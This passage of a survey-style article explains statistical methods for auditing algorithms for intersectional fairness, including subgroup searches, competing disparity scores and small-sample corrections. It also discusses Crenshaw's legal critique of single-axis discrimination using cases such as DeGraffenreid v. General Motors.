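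A follow-up paper, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, connects this measure to the earlier one. If $p$ is the overall selection rate, then for every subgroup

$$\text{discrepancy} = \frac{\text{share-weighted gap}}{p(1-p)}$$

For young married applicants this is 0.0102/(0.6435 × 0.3565) = 0.045, as before. The denominator is the same for all subgroups, so the same subgroup is always worst on both measures. Any objection to weighting by size therefore applies to both.

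Němeček and colleagues tested the search on five sets of Californian census records, the largest of which has 12 attributes and 56 million subgroups. They looked for disparities in recorded outcomes, such as who had a high income, rather than in a model's decisions. For subgroups defined by particular attribute values, the solver found the worst one and proved that it was the worst. For groups defined by weighted sums, as in the experiment on communities, it couldn't finish within the limit of nearly three hours, but it still found clearly larger violations than GerryFair did. Němeček and colleagues conclude that GerryFair may certify a model as fair when it can be shown to be unfair. The solver sometimes started from GerryFair's answer, which gave it an advantage, but the larger violations it found are still real.

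They also used the search to train models. Each time the solver proposed a model, a second search looked for a subgroup whose gap exceeded the limit of 0.01 and added a rule against that violation. No model needed more than 47 such rules, even with millions of subgroups. Accuracy fell modestly. On new data, the worst gap often exceeded the limit, mostly by less than 50%.

The toolkit *humancompatible.detect* (2025) lets other auditors run the search for the maximum discrepancy and test whether a chosen subgroup stays within a tolerance.

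### Four scores for the same decisions

A search ends with one subgroup, but someone who has to choose between two models usually wants one number for each. Four scores are common:

- The largest difference is the highest subgroup selection rate minus the lowest.
- The worst-to-best ratio is the lowest rate divided by the highest. New York's Local Law 144 uses ratios of this kind.
- Differential fairness, from Foulds and colleagues, is the largest logarithm of the ratio between two subgroups' rates, for approvals or for refusals, whichever is larger.
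- The share-weighted gap is the largest value of the measure by Kearns and colleagues.

In the next table, model A is the invented lender's model. Model B is a stricter one for the same 2,000 applicants.

| Subgroup | Applicants | Approved by A | Approved by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, married | 80 | 31 (38.75%) | 32 (40%) |
| Young, unmarried | 320 | 216 (67.5%) | 128 (40%) |
| Older, married | 400 | 260 (65%) | 88 (22%) |
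| Older, unmarried | 1,200 | 780 (65%) | 480 (40%) |

The four scores split evenly:

| Score | A | B | Fairer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference | 0.29 | 0.18 | B |
| Worst-to-best ratio | 57% | 55% | A |
| Differential fairness | 0.63 | 0.60 | B |
| Share-weighted gap | 0.010 | 0.029 | A |

Model B has the smaller difference in approval rates but the worse ratio, because its rates are low. Differential fairness reverses the order again because it also compares refusal rates. Model A refuses young married people 1.88 times as often as young unmarried people, a wider ratio than any in model B. The share-weighted gap favours A because A's worst-treated subgroup is small. Bringing each model's worst-treated subgroup up to the overall approval rate would take about 20 more approvals in model A and 58 in model B.

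Both scores based on ratios become unstable when rates are close to zero. If a model approves none of the three people in a tiny subgroup, the ratio is zero and the differential fairness score is infinite. Foulds and colleagues avoid this by adding a few imaginary people to each subgroup. Adding one imaginary approval and one imaginary refusal changes the subgroup's rate to 1/5, or 20%. Adding a tenth of an approval and a tenth of a refusal changes it to 3% instead. Compared with a subgroup at 80%, the first choice gives a score of 1.4 and the second gives 3.2, though the model's decisions are the same. Němeček and colleagues note that with many attributes this choice can determine the whole result.

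### When the choice of score decides the ranking

*Beyond Base Metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) breaks this choice into three decisions: whether to compare subgroups with each other or with the average, how to combine the gaps, and whether to give some gaps more weight. Most researchers use the largest gap by default.

Suppose the true positive rates for four subgroups are 10%, 90%, 90% and 90% under one model and 10%, 40%, 60% and 90% under another. The largest difference is 0.80 for both. Adding up the six gaps between pairs of subgroups gives 2.4 for the first model and 2.6 for the second, so the first looks fairer. Squaring the gaps before adding them gives 1.92 and 1.36, so the second looks fairer, because squaring gives more weight to the large gaps between the first model's isolated subgroup and the other three.

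Monnier and colleagues trained seven standard models to predict high income from US census records and compared true positive rates across ten subgroups by sex and race. Each model was the fairest by at least one score. A support vector machine ranked fairest by the largest difference between subgroups but least fair by the share of gaps above a threshold. The researchers give no margins of error, so chance may explain some of the differences in ranking, but the choice of score clearly can't be left to a model's vendor.

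Rankings by different scores tend to differ more as the number of subgroups grows. In 1,000 randomly generated sets of rates for four subgroups, the correlations between these rankings were between 0.73 and 0.87, where 1 means identical rankings. With eight subgroups, they fell to between 0.49 and 0.79. Random rates are not typical of real models, so these results are better evidence of the trend than of its size.

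They advise first deciding which pattern of gaps would be worst. In criminal justice, where the worst outcome may be one group facing a much higher risk of wrongful imprisonment, they suggest counting only large gaps. For broad income inequality, they suggest adding up all the gaps. They leave open whether to weight subgroups by size. Giving large subgroups more weight reduces the influence of noisy estimates, while giving small ones more weight draws attention to people whom other checks overlook.

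They accept that automated systems often need a single score. When a person makes the decision, a table showing each subgroup's rate and size avoids most of the problem.

### What weighting by size does to small groups

Himmelreich and colleagues argue in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that the share-weighted gap violates a minimal requirement of justice, that the standard of fairness should not be lower for some groups than for others. Under a fixed limit, a group ten times smaller may have a gap ten times larger. With a limit of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection, because even a gap of 100 percentage points would pass.

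In the Spanish data, the model could refuse every young borrower with children and still stay under a limit of 0.01 on the share-weighted gap. These 1,467 people make up 1.1% of borrowers, and the model approves about 77% of all borrowers, so refusing all of them would produce a share-weighted gap of about 0.0087. Refusing all 583 young married people, who had the largest gap in the study, would produce a share-weighted gap of 0.0034.

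A second objection is that collecting more data on a group can make an unchanged model fail the audit. Himmelreich and colleagues imagine a model that is 85% accurate overall but only 15% accurate for one group, a gap of 0.7. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the auditor collects more data on the group until it makes up 20%, the weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Under any limit between these two values, the model passes before the extra data is added and fails afterwards. The paper gives the second value as 0.014, but the correct figure strengthens the argument because it widens the range of limits for which this happens. A developer who wants to pass therefore has a reason to keep the group small in the data. The example also keeps overall accuracy at 85%, although adding so many badly predicted people would lower it to about 72%. With that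 correction, the weighted gap is 0.11, which hardly changes the argument.

An auditor who knows the group's share of the population can solve this second problem by using that share, which is the one the definition refers to, instead of the group's share of the sample. Extra data would then only make the estimate more precise. The first objection remains, because a small group's share of the population is still small.

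Kearns and colleagues give a statistical reason for the weighting. A selection rate measured on $n$ people has a standard error of at most $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, so in a sample of 10,000, the rate for a subgroup of 25 people can be off by 10 percentage points by chance. Among millions of subgroups, some tiny ones will have very large gaps by chance alone, and a search for the largest unweighted gap would nearly always return one of them. Multiplying each gap by the subgroup's share of the sample reduces the standard error for the 25 people from 0.10 to 0.00025. For a subgroup of any size, the weighted standard error is at most about $0.5/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.005$, so one limit can apply to all subgroups.

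The weighting adds no information about the small group, however, because it shrinks the gap and its standard error by the same factor. A gap of 40 points among those 25 people is four standard errors from zero with or without it. A search could instead rank subgroups by the ratio of the gap to its standard error, which amounts to multiplying the gap by the square root of the share. Conditional Bias Scan scores subgroups in roughly this way. For example, multiplying by the share turns a gap of 0.30 in a subgroup of 1% into 0.003 and a gap of 0.03 in a subgroup of 20% into 0.006, so the larger subgroup ranks as the worse treated. Multiplying by the square root of the share gives 0.030 and 0.013, which puts the smaller subgroup first. After the search selects a subgroup, the auditor can judge its unweighted gap by the same tolerance as everyone else's.

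## Telling a real subgroup gap from chance

A search for the worst-treated subgroup always finds one, even if the system treats everyone alike. Suppose a model gets 30% of people wrong in every group, and an auditor tests it on 1,600 people. The more finely the auditor splits them, the worse the model looks:

| Groups | People in each | Standard error of each rate | Expected gap between best and worst |
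|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | 0.016 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 200 | 0.032 | 0.09 |
| 32 | 50 | 0.065 | 0.27 |

With 32 groups, the lowest error rate will typically be about 17% and the highest about 43% by chance. The model would almost never pass a check with a tolerance of 0.10, even though it has no underlying disparity. Each rate now comes from a sixteenth as many people, which makes its standard error four times as large. The auditor also picks the extremes from 32 rates instead of two, which widens the expected gap by a further factor of 3.7.

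Even a modest list of attributes produces far more than 32 groups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* counts 2,592 subgroups from three yes/no attributes, gender with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities, before adding age. If the 129,457 Spanish borrowers were spread evenly over that many groups, each would have 50 people. Even if every group had the same true rate of 30%, the expected gap between the best and worst groups would be about 45 percentage points by chance alone. A critic of intersectional audits can therefore argue that any fine enough split would produce gaps like those reported in the audits.

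### Uncertainty, many comparisons and a biased maximum

Each group's measured error rate is uncertain, even if the auditor checks only that group. In a group of 50, chance alone can make a true error rate of 30% look 13 points higher or lower.

This uncertainty depends on how many people the rate is calculated from, which can be far fewer than the group contains. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) tests predictions of which hospital patients will die, for 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and type of insurance. The groups have between 9 and 817 patients, but the median group has only five deaths. The share of deaths that the model predicted ranges from 33% to 100%. If the model's true rate were 75% in every group, then in a group with five deaths it would predict all five 24% of the time and at most two of them 10% of the time. Thirty such groups would therefore show a similar range without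 any disparity. The paper bases its main comparison on groups with at least 100 patients and at least five deaths, and still finds substantial differences. But one of those larger groups has exactly five deaths, so its rate is as uncertain as that of a much smaller group with five deaths.

Testing many groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an auditor tests 32 separate groups at the usual 5% level, a fair model has an 81% chance of failing at least one test. With 2,592 groups, the auditor should expect about 130 false alarms. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but the auditor then needs more people to detect a real gap. The next table shows roughly how many people an auditor needs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.10 from a known rate of 30%.

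| Groups tested | People needed in each | People needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 165 | 165 |
| 32 | 340 | 11,000 |
| 2,592 | 550 | 1.4 million |

The number per group only triples or so, but few datasets come near the total, and some subgroups don't have 550 members to test.

Even with wider margins and stricter tests, the reported disparity still tends to be too high. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that the usual summaries of disparity, including the gap between the best and worst groups, overstate the true differences on average. Sampling errors in each group's rate average out, but the largest gap is still biased upward because the auditor always subtracts the lowest observed rate from the highest. For example, if two groups have the same true rate, an error in either direction creates an apparent gap between them.

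Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people split into 5 to 150 equal groups. All six summary measures of disparity they tried were too high, and the overestimate grew with the number of groups. A model could therefore look more unfair by language, with 40 groups, than by age, with 15, even when the true differences are the same. Lum and colleagues warn that developers who trust such figures may retrain a fair model and make it less accurate for everyone.

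The objection is weak for audits with a few large groups. If IBM's program had been equally accurate for all four groups in *Gender Shades*, chance would have produced a gap in accuracy of about 0.04, but the measured gap was 0.34.

### Correcting the largest gap

For one summary, the variance of the groups' rates, the size of the bias is known exactly:

$$\text{expected variance of the measured rates} = \text{true variance} + \text{average squared standard error}$$

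In the example with 32 groups, the true variance is zero and the second term is 0.065² = 0.0042. An auditor can estimate that term and subtract it.

The margin of error needs a correction too. Statisticians often estimate it by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the data at random, with repeats, and seeing how much the figure varies. This resampling adds random variation to what is already in the data. In a simulation by Lum and colleagues with 100 groups that all had the same true accuracy, bootstrapped 95% ranges never contained the true variance, even after the subtraction. When nearly twice as much noise was subtracted from each bootstrap sample, the ranges contained the true value in over 99% of runs when the groups had equal accuracy and 93% to 95% when they did not.

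They also trained a model to predict high income from 1994 US census records and compared its results by race, by age and by 40 combinations of the two. The ordinary variance showed a statistically significant disparity in true positive rates, but the corrected one did not. Some groups were tiny; only about 15 people in the test data were over 85. The corrected result leaves open whether the true positive rates really differ.

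A variance also doesn't show which group fares badly, and it can miss a problem confined to one group. If one of the 32 groups of 50 had an error rate 0.20 above the rest, the true variance would be 0.00125, and chance alone often shifts the corrected estimate by that much.

*KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing clinical risk models, compares the largest gap with what chance would produce. It shuffles the group labels 5,000 times among patients with the same outcome, each time recording the widest gap in error rates between any two groups. In the 32-group example, shuffling would produce a gap above about 0.35 only 5% of the time. A measured gap of 0.27 would therefore be consistent with chance, while one of 0.40 would need an explanation. The tool does not test groups below a minimum size, and it reports the smallest gap it could have detected so that readers don't take a null result from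 too little data as evidence of no disparity.

Testing on fresh data is a simpler solution. If a group had the highest error rate in one sample only by chance, its expected error rate in a new sample is still 30%. An auditor with only one dataset can search for groups in one half and test them in the other. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) suggests this approach when the number of possible groups is unlimited. The disadvantage is that a subgroup of 50 has only 25 members left for the test.

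### Who has to prove what

Even with correct margins, many small groups will have a range that includes both acceptable and unacceptable results. Himmelreich and colleagues propose two tests that treat such groups in opposite ways. Both tests require a minimum accuracy $c$ for every group. Both also calculate the same range for each group, where $m$ is the measured accuracy and $n$ the number of people:

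$$m \pm 1.64\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}}$$

The optimist's test presumes that the model is adequate, and fails it only if the top of some group's range is below $c$. The pessimist's test presumes that the model is inadequate, and passes it only if the bottom of every group's range is above $c$. These are the verdicts for a single group when the standard is 75%:

| Correct answers | Accuracy | Range | Optimist | Pessimist |
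|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 of 50 | 70% | 59% to 81% | Pass | Fail |
| 700 of 1,000 | 70% | 68% to 72% | Fail | Fail |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 71% to 89% | Pass | Fail |
| 800 of 1,000 | 80% | 78% to 82% | Pass | Pass |

With 1,000 people, the verdict depends on the model's accuracy. With 50, it depends only on which test the auditor chose.

The verdicts can be far apart on real data. In Himmelreich and colleagues' results for the German Credit dataset, the optimist's test would accept a standard of up to 94% accuracy and the pessimist's only up to 12%. The second figure comes from a group of two men aged 25 or under who were divorced or separated. (Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers measured accuracy partly on the data they had used for training.)

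The optimist's test can reward a developer for not collecting data, since a model that is right 70% of the time passes when tested on 50 people but fails when tested on 1,000. Himmelreich and colleagues checked this on 18 datasets by retraining models with increasing numbers of people from the group that determined the test result. The optimist's score mostly rose because the extra data improved the models. But the experiment doesn't cover a developer who tests an unchanged model on more people, which would narrow the uncertainty range and tend to lower the optimist's score.

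The pessimist's test encourages developers to collect data, but few models could pass it when there are many small groups. If the standard is 75% accuracy and a model is 80% accurate for a group, the group needs about 170 people for the model to have even a 50% chance of passing for that group. The optimist's test needs a correction for the number of groups, since a good model can fail because of chance errors in one group, but the pessimist's test doesn't need one because the model must pass for every group.

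Neither test compares groups with each other, so a model that was right 80% of the time for Black women and 99% of the time for everyone else could pass both at a standard of 75%. The formula also fails in the smallest groups. If a model classifies all five members of a group correctly, the range has zero width and the model passes even the pessimist's test at a standard of 100%. A model that is right only 55% of the time would get all five right one time in 20.

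### Tests that adapt to the size of the group

In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) avoid this failure by using different methods for large and small groups. They compare a group's selection rate with everyone else's, and report a violation only if the 95% range for the gap excludes zero. If the group and the rest of the population each include at least 30 approved and 30 refused people, they calculate the range from a standard error. Otherwise they start by treating every possible selection rate as equally likely, then work out which rates remain plausible given the decisions. For a group of five people who were all approved, this gives a selection rate between 54% and 99.6%.

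Some groups are too small for any result to count as a violation. Suppose a lender refuses 90% of applicants. A fair lender would refuse all 34 members of a group by chance 2.8% of the time, which is above the test's 2.5% threshold. So it takes at least 35 people, all refused, to establish a violation. Ferrara and colleagues call group sizes below this minimum the "no-power" zone. The minimum is lower when refusals are less common. If the lender refuses half of all applicants, nine refusals in a group of ten are enough.

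They compared their method with a fixed tolerance of 0.10 on COMPAS and census data, using 20 random training-test splits of each dataset. For one small COMPAS group, the fixed tolerance flagged a violation in about half the splits, while their method found insufficient evidence in all 20. For a large census group, the fixed tolerance missed a gap that was too consistent to be chance.

That second result is an improvement only if the gap is large enough to matter. With 100,000 people in each of two groups, the difference between selection rates of 50% and 49.5% is statistically significant, but few people would call it unfair. An auditor can avoid flagging such small gaps by testing whether a gap exceeds the tolerance rather than zero. The basic procedure also tests each group separately at the 5% level, so an audit of many groups still needs a correction for multiple testing.

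Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (June 2026), continues this work. It uses the term "resolution limit" for the smallest gap a test can detect in a group of a given size. Ferrara combines the test with other checks, because a gap too large to be explained by chance may still come from a legitimate feature such as education. Equal selection rates can also hide a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another.

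The size-adaptive test is most likely to miss discrimination against the smallest groups. A lender that deliberately refused all 34 members of an ethnic minority would pass if it refused 90% of everyone else.

### Margins that hold for every group at once

Cherian and Candès calculate margins of error that are valid for all groups simultaneously. They draw several hundred bootstrap samples and, in each one, find the group whose gap moved furthest from its original value, after adjusting for group size. They base every group's margin on the value that this largest movement stays below in 90% of the samples. The gaps of overlapping groups, such as women and Black women, tend to move together. Because the method accounts for this, it can detect more gaps than the Bonferroni correction, which ignores overlap.

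The method applies a stricter standard to clearing a group than to raising an alarm. Wrongly certifying that a group's gap is within the tolerance could conceal harm, so the method limits the chance of issuing even one false certificate to 10%. A false alarm mostly leads to further investigation, so the method allows up to 10% of alarms to be wrong on average. If it raises alarms for 20 groups, about two may be false.

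They applied this to COMPAS scores for 6,781 defendants, looking for combinations of race, sex and age in which people who did not reoffend were rated high-risk unusually often. The method flagged nearly every group under 25 as having a rate more than five points above average. Among Black defendants, it flagged the younger ones, which a comparison by race alone could not have shown. They also checked how often people rated high-risk went on to reoffend. By that measure, the method flagged only women, women under 25 and white women under 25 as groups for whom a high-risk rating was less reliable than average.

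The guarantee holds only for large samples. In tests on artificial data, ranges meant to be right for all groups in 90% of trials were right in 82% to 84% with only 100 cases. The method also often failed to certify groups that qualified. In one test, where the groups were intervals of a single variable, it certified 15% of qualifying groups with 100 cases and 71% with 1,600. In another test, it never certified more than about 6%.

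Very small groups have the widest margins of error. With the settings Cherian and Candès use in their examples, halving the size of a group that makes up less than 1% of the data quadruples its margin of error. Young married people, who had the largest gap in the Spanish study, were 0.45% of borrowers. A method that gives one guarantee for all groups may therefore be unable to clear or flag the group with the largest gap.

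### Borrowing data from related groups

Small groups often share attributes with larger ones. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) use this to improve estimates of a model's performance in the small ones, in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. They tested a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Among 5,000 patients, 620 were women over 80, but only six of these were Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of race, age and gender, eight had fewer than ten people.

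Their regression predicts each group's rate from its race, age and gender, a few medical characteristics, and a separate adjustment for the group itself. A penalty pulls these effects towards zero unless the data support them. With no penalty, the regression reproduces the raw rates, while a very strong penalty gives every group the same rate. The researchers choose the penalty strength that gives the best predictions on data left out of the fitting.

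A simpler method that they also tested shows what this does to small groups. It moves each raw rate towards the overall average:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{average} + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\text{raw rate} - \text{average})$$

Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true rates across groups, and $\sigma$ is the standard error of the group's observed rate. Suppose the average error rate is 30% and $\tau$ is 0.05. If a model gets three of six people in a group wrong, the raw rate of 50% becomes an estimate of 31%. If it gets 300 of 600 wrong, the estimate is 47%.

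The 5,000 patients came from a set of about 74,000 hospital admissions, so Herlihy and colleagues could compare their estimates with the true rates. The regression was much more accurate than the raw rates, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Its 95% ranges were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about 95% of the time. Even so, the researchers found no significant differences between groups in how often the model missed patients who did return. They concluded that the samples were too small to show whether the groups' rates differed.

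Pooling works when people who share attributes get similar results, and an interaction between attributes breaks that assumption. In the Spanish data, neither youth nor marriage was a disadvantage on its own. If an auditor had records of only ten young married borrowers, a pooled estimate would show almost no gap for them, because it would rely on other young people and other married people. Pooling is therefore most likely to mislead when a small group has a disadvantage that its separate attributes don't predict, which is the case intersectional audits exist to find. With more data on the group, its own results count for more and the problem shrinks.

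### Counting only what exceeds the noise

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score that counts only the part of a gap that chance can't explain. Each group's score is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's 95% range. The Spanish gap of −0.151 for young married people would count as about 0.08. The gap of −0.144 for young people with three or more children would count as zero, because its range includes zero. The model's overall score is the average across all groups. The method doesn't adjust the ranges for the number of groups, so a fair model tested on many groups will usually score slightly above zero.

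The paper also counts how many groups have a significant gap in true positive rate under an ordinary model, after correcting for the number of tests. The counts were about 27 of 35 groups in COMPAS, 61 of 221 in the census data, and an average of 0.3 of 31 in German Credit. The low count for German Credit doesn't show that it is the fairest of the three, because its test set had only 500 people, compared with about 2,500 for COMPAS and 40,000 for the census data.

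An experiment in the same paper gives the best evidence that mistaking noise for unfairness can make a model's predictions worse. The researchers trained models with a penalty that mostly ignored gaps without statistical support. On German Credit, these models predicted about as well as an ordinary model. When they instead applied a strong penalty to every gap, the predictions became about as poor as predicting a 50% chance of repayment for everybody.

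Ignoring uncertain gaps can also mean missing real ones. To measure how often this happens, the researchers created groups with a true positive rate of 70%, against 85% for everyone else. The test detected this gap in 9% of runs when a group had five people who merited the favourable decision, 52% when it had 30, and 95% when it had 120. In a related experiment, the test also flagged 7% of groups that had no gap, so for the smallest groups it could barely distinguish a real disadvantage of 15 points from none.

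*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends describing such groups as unresolved and publishing their raw gaps, ranges and sizes, along with the smallest gap the test could have detected. The auditor can then collect more data or merge similar groups. If neither is possible, the paper suggests looking at how the system makes decisions, including the features it uses and any documented practices. For example, a lender might deduct points for each dependent child unless the applicant has ten years of credit history. That rule disadvantages young parents regardless of how many of them are in the records.

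## The argument that single-axis thinking underestimates harm

A written rule can be evidence of discrimination even when a group is too small for statistical analysis, and US courts were judging such rules long before algorithm audits existed. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, examined three court decisions in cases that Black women had brought against employers under Title VII, the federal ban on job discrimination. Crenshaw called the courts' habit of treating race and sex as separate questions a "single-axis framework" and argued that it erases Black women from the legal understanding of discrimination.

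### DeGraffenreid v. General Motors

The best known of the three cases concerned layoffs at a General Motors (GM) plant in St. Louis. The facts appear in the Eighth Circuit's appeal ruling, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Before 1970, the plant had employed only one Black woman, a janitor. Until May 1970, GM kept all women off the assembly line, except in areas where they could go home after nine hours without disrupting production. Some women made seats and upholstery in the "cushion room", but none were Black. GM hired 154 Black women between 1970 and 1973, 137 of them in 1973.

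When a recession came, GM followed its union agreement and laid off the most recently hired workers first. In January 1974 the workforce fell from 8,561 to 6,378, and every Black woman except the janitor lost her job. That is 99% of Black women, compared with about 24% of everyone else.

Five of the women sued GM and the union. They argued that the seniority rule carried earlier discrimination forward, because they would have had enough seniority to keep their jobs if GM had been willing to hire them sooner. The district court ruled against them in 1976, holding that they could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". It rejected the sex claim partly because GM had hired women for years before Title VII took effect. The court accepted that the race claim might be valid but wanted to join it to another race case against GM, and dismissed it when the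 judge in that case refused.

Crenshaw points out that the women GM hired in the early years were white. The court treated their jobs as evidence that GM could not have discriminated against Black women on the basis of sex. Joining the race case would not have helped the Black women much either. The workers in that case later won in part, but the court never considered the seniority system.

The court asked whether GM had hired any women, not how often it hired them. A comparison of hiring rates by sex would probably have shown a large gap, so the ruling is not an example of a statistical check that passed. The layoffs illustrate dilution better. The opinion doesn't give the number of Black men at the plant, but suppose there were 1,500 and GM laid off 24% of them, the same share as of white workers. The layoff rate for all Black workers would then be 31%, only 7 points higher than the white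 rate and within a tolerance of 0.10, even though nearly every Black woman lost her job.

The Eighth Circuit did "not subscribe entirely" to the district court's reasoning, but it upheld part of the dismissal because of two new Supreme Court opinions, *Teamsters v. United States* and *United Air Lines v. Evans*. These protected genuine seniority systems even where they prolong the effects of past discrimination. The women would therefore probably have lost their challenge to the layoffs even if the courts had recognised them as a group and compared them correctly.

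### When the court sees too much difference

In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983), a Black woman alleged discrimination in promotions. Men held between 93% and 98% of supervisory jobs at the company, so the overall figures for women would have been her best evidence. The court would not let her represent all women, because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. She was therefore limited to statistics on Black women, and the court counted only the Black women it considered qualified. It added that promoting two more Black women to supervisor would have produced the expected number.

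The court in *Payne v. Travenol* made a different mistake. Two Black women sued a pharmaceutical company on behalf of all Black employees at one plant. The court narrowed the class to Black women because it thought their interests conflicted with those of Black men. It then found extensive racial discrimination but awarded back pay and seniority only to the women.

Crenshaw anticipates the objection that her criticisms are inconsistent, because she faults courts for treating Black women as too similar to others in one case and too different in the next. She answers with an analogy to traffic at an intersection, where cars can hit someone from any one direction or from several at once. Black women may face the discrimination that white women face, the kind that Black men face, both together, or something specific to Black women that is not the sum of the two. Only the last requires an interaction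 between race and sex, so an audit that looked only for interactions would miss much of the harm Crenshaw describes.

### The general argument

The cases support a broader argument about how the law defines discrimination:

1. The law starts with a category, such as race or sex, and assumes that a discriminator treats everyone in it alike.
2. It tests a claim by asking whether the person would have fared better "but for" that one characteristic.
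3. People with no other disadvantage can most easily answer yes. White women's experience therefore becomes the model of sex discrimination, and the experience of the most privileged Black people becomes the model of race discrimination.
4. When people within a category fare differently, courts conclude that nobody discriminated against the category, or that its members have conflicting interests.
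5. Someone with several disadvantages gets protection only if her experience resembles one of the standard models.

Crenshaw compares the result to a crowded basement in which people stand on each other's shoulders, with those who have the most disadvantages at the bottom. Only the people with a single disadvantage are high enough to climb out through a hatch in the ceiling.

The three cases illustrate this reasoning well, but they are weaker support for Crenshaw's further claim that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism", because a court opinion doesn't measure the separate effects or their sum. Studies that do measure them give mixed results. *Gender Shades* found far more errors for darker-skinned women than the separate gaps would predict, but in the résumé experiment with GPT-3.5 the interaction favoured Black women, and Black men scored lowest.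 The legal argument doesn't depend on which group fares worst. Those Black men would have had the same difficulty in court as the women at GM, because the model scored Black women highly and slightly favoured white women over white men.

### Three meanings of "underestimates harm"

The claim that single-axis thinking underestimates harm can mean that the measured gap is smaller than the real one, that disadvantages keep falling on the same people, or that the remedy goes to the wrong people. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

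To show that a measured gap is too small, an auditor needs subgroup rates and single-attribute rates from the same decisions, with margins of error. The Spanish loan study and the police face searches provide both. Severity depends on how far behind a subgroup is, so people who are 16 points behind are equally badly off whether two separate gaps or one interaction put them there. An auditor who overlooks the interaction misjudges the cause, and so perhaps the remedy, but not the size of the harm. Kanubala and Valera, whose simulation tested whether subgroup metrics detect interaction, warn instead that metrics which miss it may underestimate how severe discrimination is.

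Even a perfect subgroup audit of one system can't detect disadvantage that repeats across systems. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of creditworthy women and 15% of creditworthy men. Each lender passes its audit with a gap of 0.05. If the refusals are independent, fewer than one in 3,000 creditworthy women are refused by all five. If all five lenders refuse the same women, one in five creditworthy women can't borrow from any of them. Telling these situations apart would require following the same applicants from lender to lender.

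A remedy can close a gap without helping the people furthest behind. Suppose a lender approves 70% of men, 65% of white women and 45% of Black women, and that 200 of its 1,000 female applicants are Black. The rate for all women is 61%, so the lender needs 90 more approvals to close the gap with men. It could give all 90 to white women, whose rate would rise to 76%, and leave Black women at 45%. Detecting this requires comparing each subgroup's results before and after the remedy. In *Travenol*, a remedy did miss some of the people harmed, although they were Black men.

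### Whether finer groups are enough

Some critics who share Crenshaw's concerns think that subgroup audits miss the point of intersectionality. In *Where Fairness Fails* (2019), Anna Lauren Hoffmann argues that research on fair algorithms has inherited the limits of antidiscrimination law. Researchers look for individual culprits, such as a biased programmer or a faulty dataset. They study disadvantage without asking how the same arrangements produce advantage for others, and they focus on a narrow set of goods, such as loans and jobs. Adding another attribute to the analysis does not remove these limits.

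The philosopher Youjin Kong makes a related case in *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (2022). Most researchers call an algorithm intersectionally fair if its results are roughly equal across subgroups. Kong objects that this definition is about the intersection of attributes, such as race and gender, whereas intersectionality is mainly about the intersection of racism and sexism. An algorithm could meet this definition while doing nothing about either. Kanubala and Valera also note a wider concern that audits reduce historical and structural discrimination to disparities in data, which obscures its causes.

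The GM plant shows what these critics mean. A table of layoffs by race and sex would show the rates of 99% and 24%, but not what produced them. In its defence, GM cited state laws that limited women to nine hours a day and kept them away from moving machinery, and acknowledged that its height and weight limits may have reduced the number of women it hired. None of this explains why the cushion room had no Black women. Black women were hired late, so under the union agreement they were among the first to be laid off. Laying them off at the same rate as the whole workforce would have saved about 115 of their jobs, but Black women would still have been less than 2% of the plant's workers.

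Someone still has to prove that a wrong occurred, and a measured gap is often the only way to do so. Under US law, a claim based on unequal effects begins with statistics, and Moore's claim failed largely because the court left her with too few people for a statistical comparison. Knowing the history of racism or sexism doesn't tell us whether a particular lender's model treats a particular group badly this year. Measurement is also the only way to find out whether a fix worked.

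This reply answers anyone who would abandon the audits, but it is compatible with Hoffmann and Kong's point that equal rates do not make a system just. An auditor who finds a gap should therefore also investigate the rules and history behind it, and a developer whose model has no gaps should not advertise it as intersectionally fair.

### Whether the splitting ever ends

The district court in *DeGraffenreid* feared that new protected groups, "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination", would open a Pandora's box. Kong describes a similar dilemma for auditors, who must either keep dividing people into smaller groups or stop at an arbitrary point and risk missing unfairness within the groups they leave undivided.

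The number of possible subgroups grows quickly as attributes are added. Wolters, in *Beyond Silos* (2024), counts 131,036 combinations of between two and 15 of the 17 attributes that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. If every attribute had just two values, these combinations would define about 128 million subgroups of people. Wolters adds that more than three or four attributes are unlikely to matter in any one situation, which reduces the list to about 3,200 combinations.

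A court needs to test only the combinations that plaintiffs name, rather than work through such a list. In *DeGraffenreid* there was only one. Crenshaw observes that courts already accept one compound group without noticing. Under single-axis reasoning, a white man who complains of "reverse discrimination" could not prove race discrimination if the employer treats white women well, or sex discrimination if it treats Black men well. Yet Crenshaw found no case in which a court had rejected such a claim because it combined race and sex.

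Auditors have a harder problem, because they have to choose groups before anyone complains. They could stop dividing groups when the data become too thin for a reliable rate. That is a sensible limit on measurement, but smaller groups can still be wronged, since a lender can mistreat a group of six people as easily as a group of 6,000.

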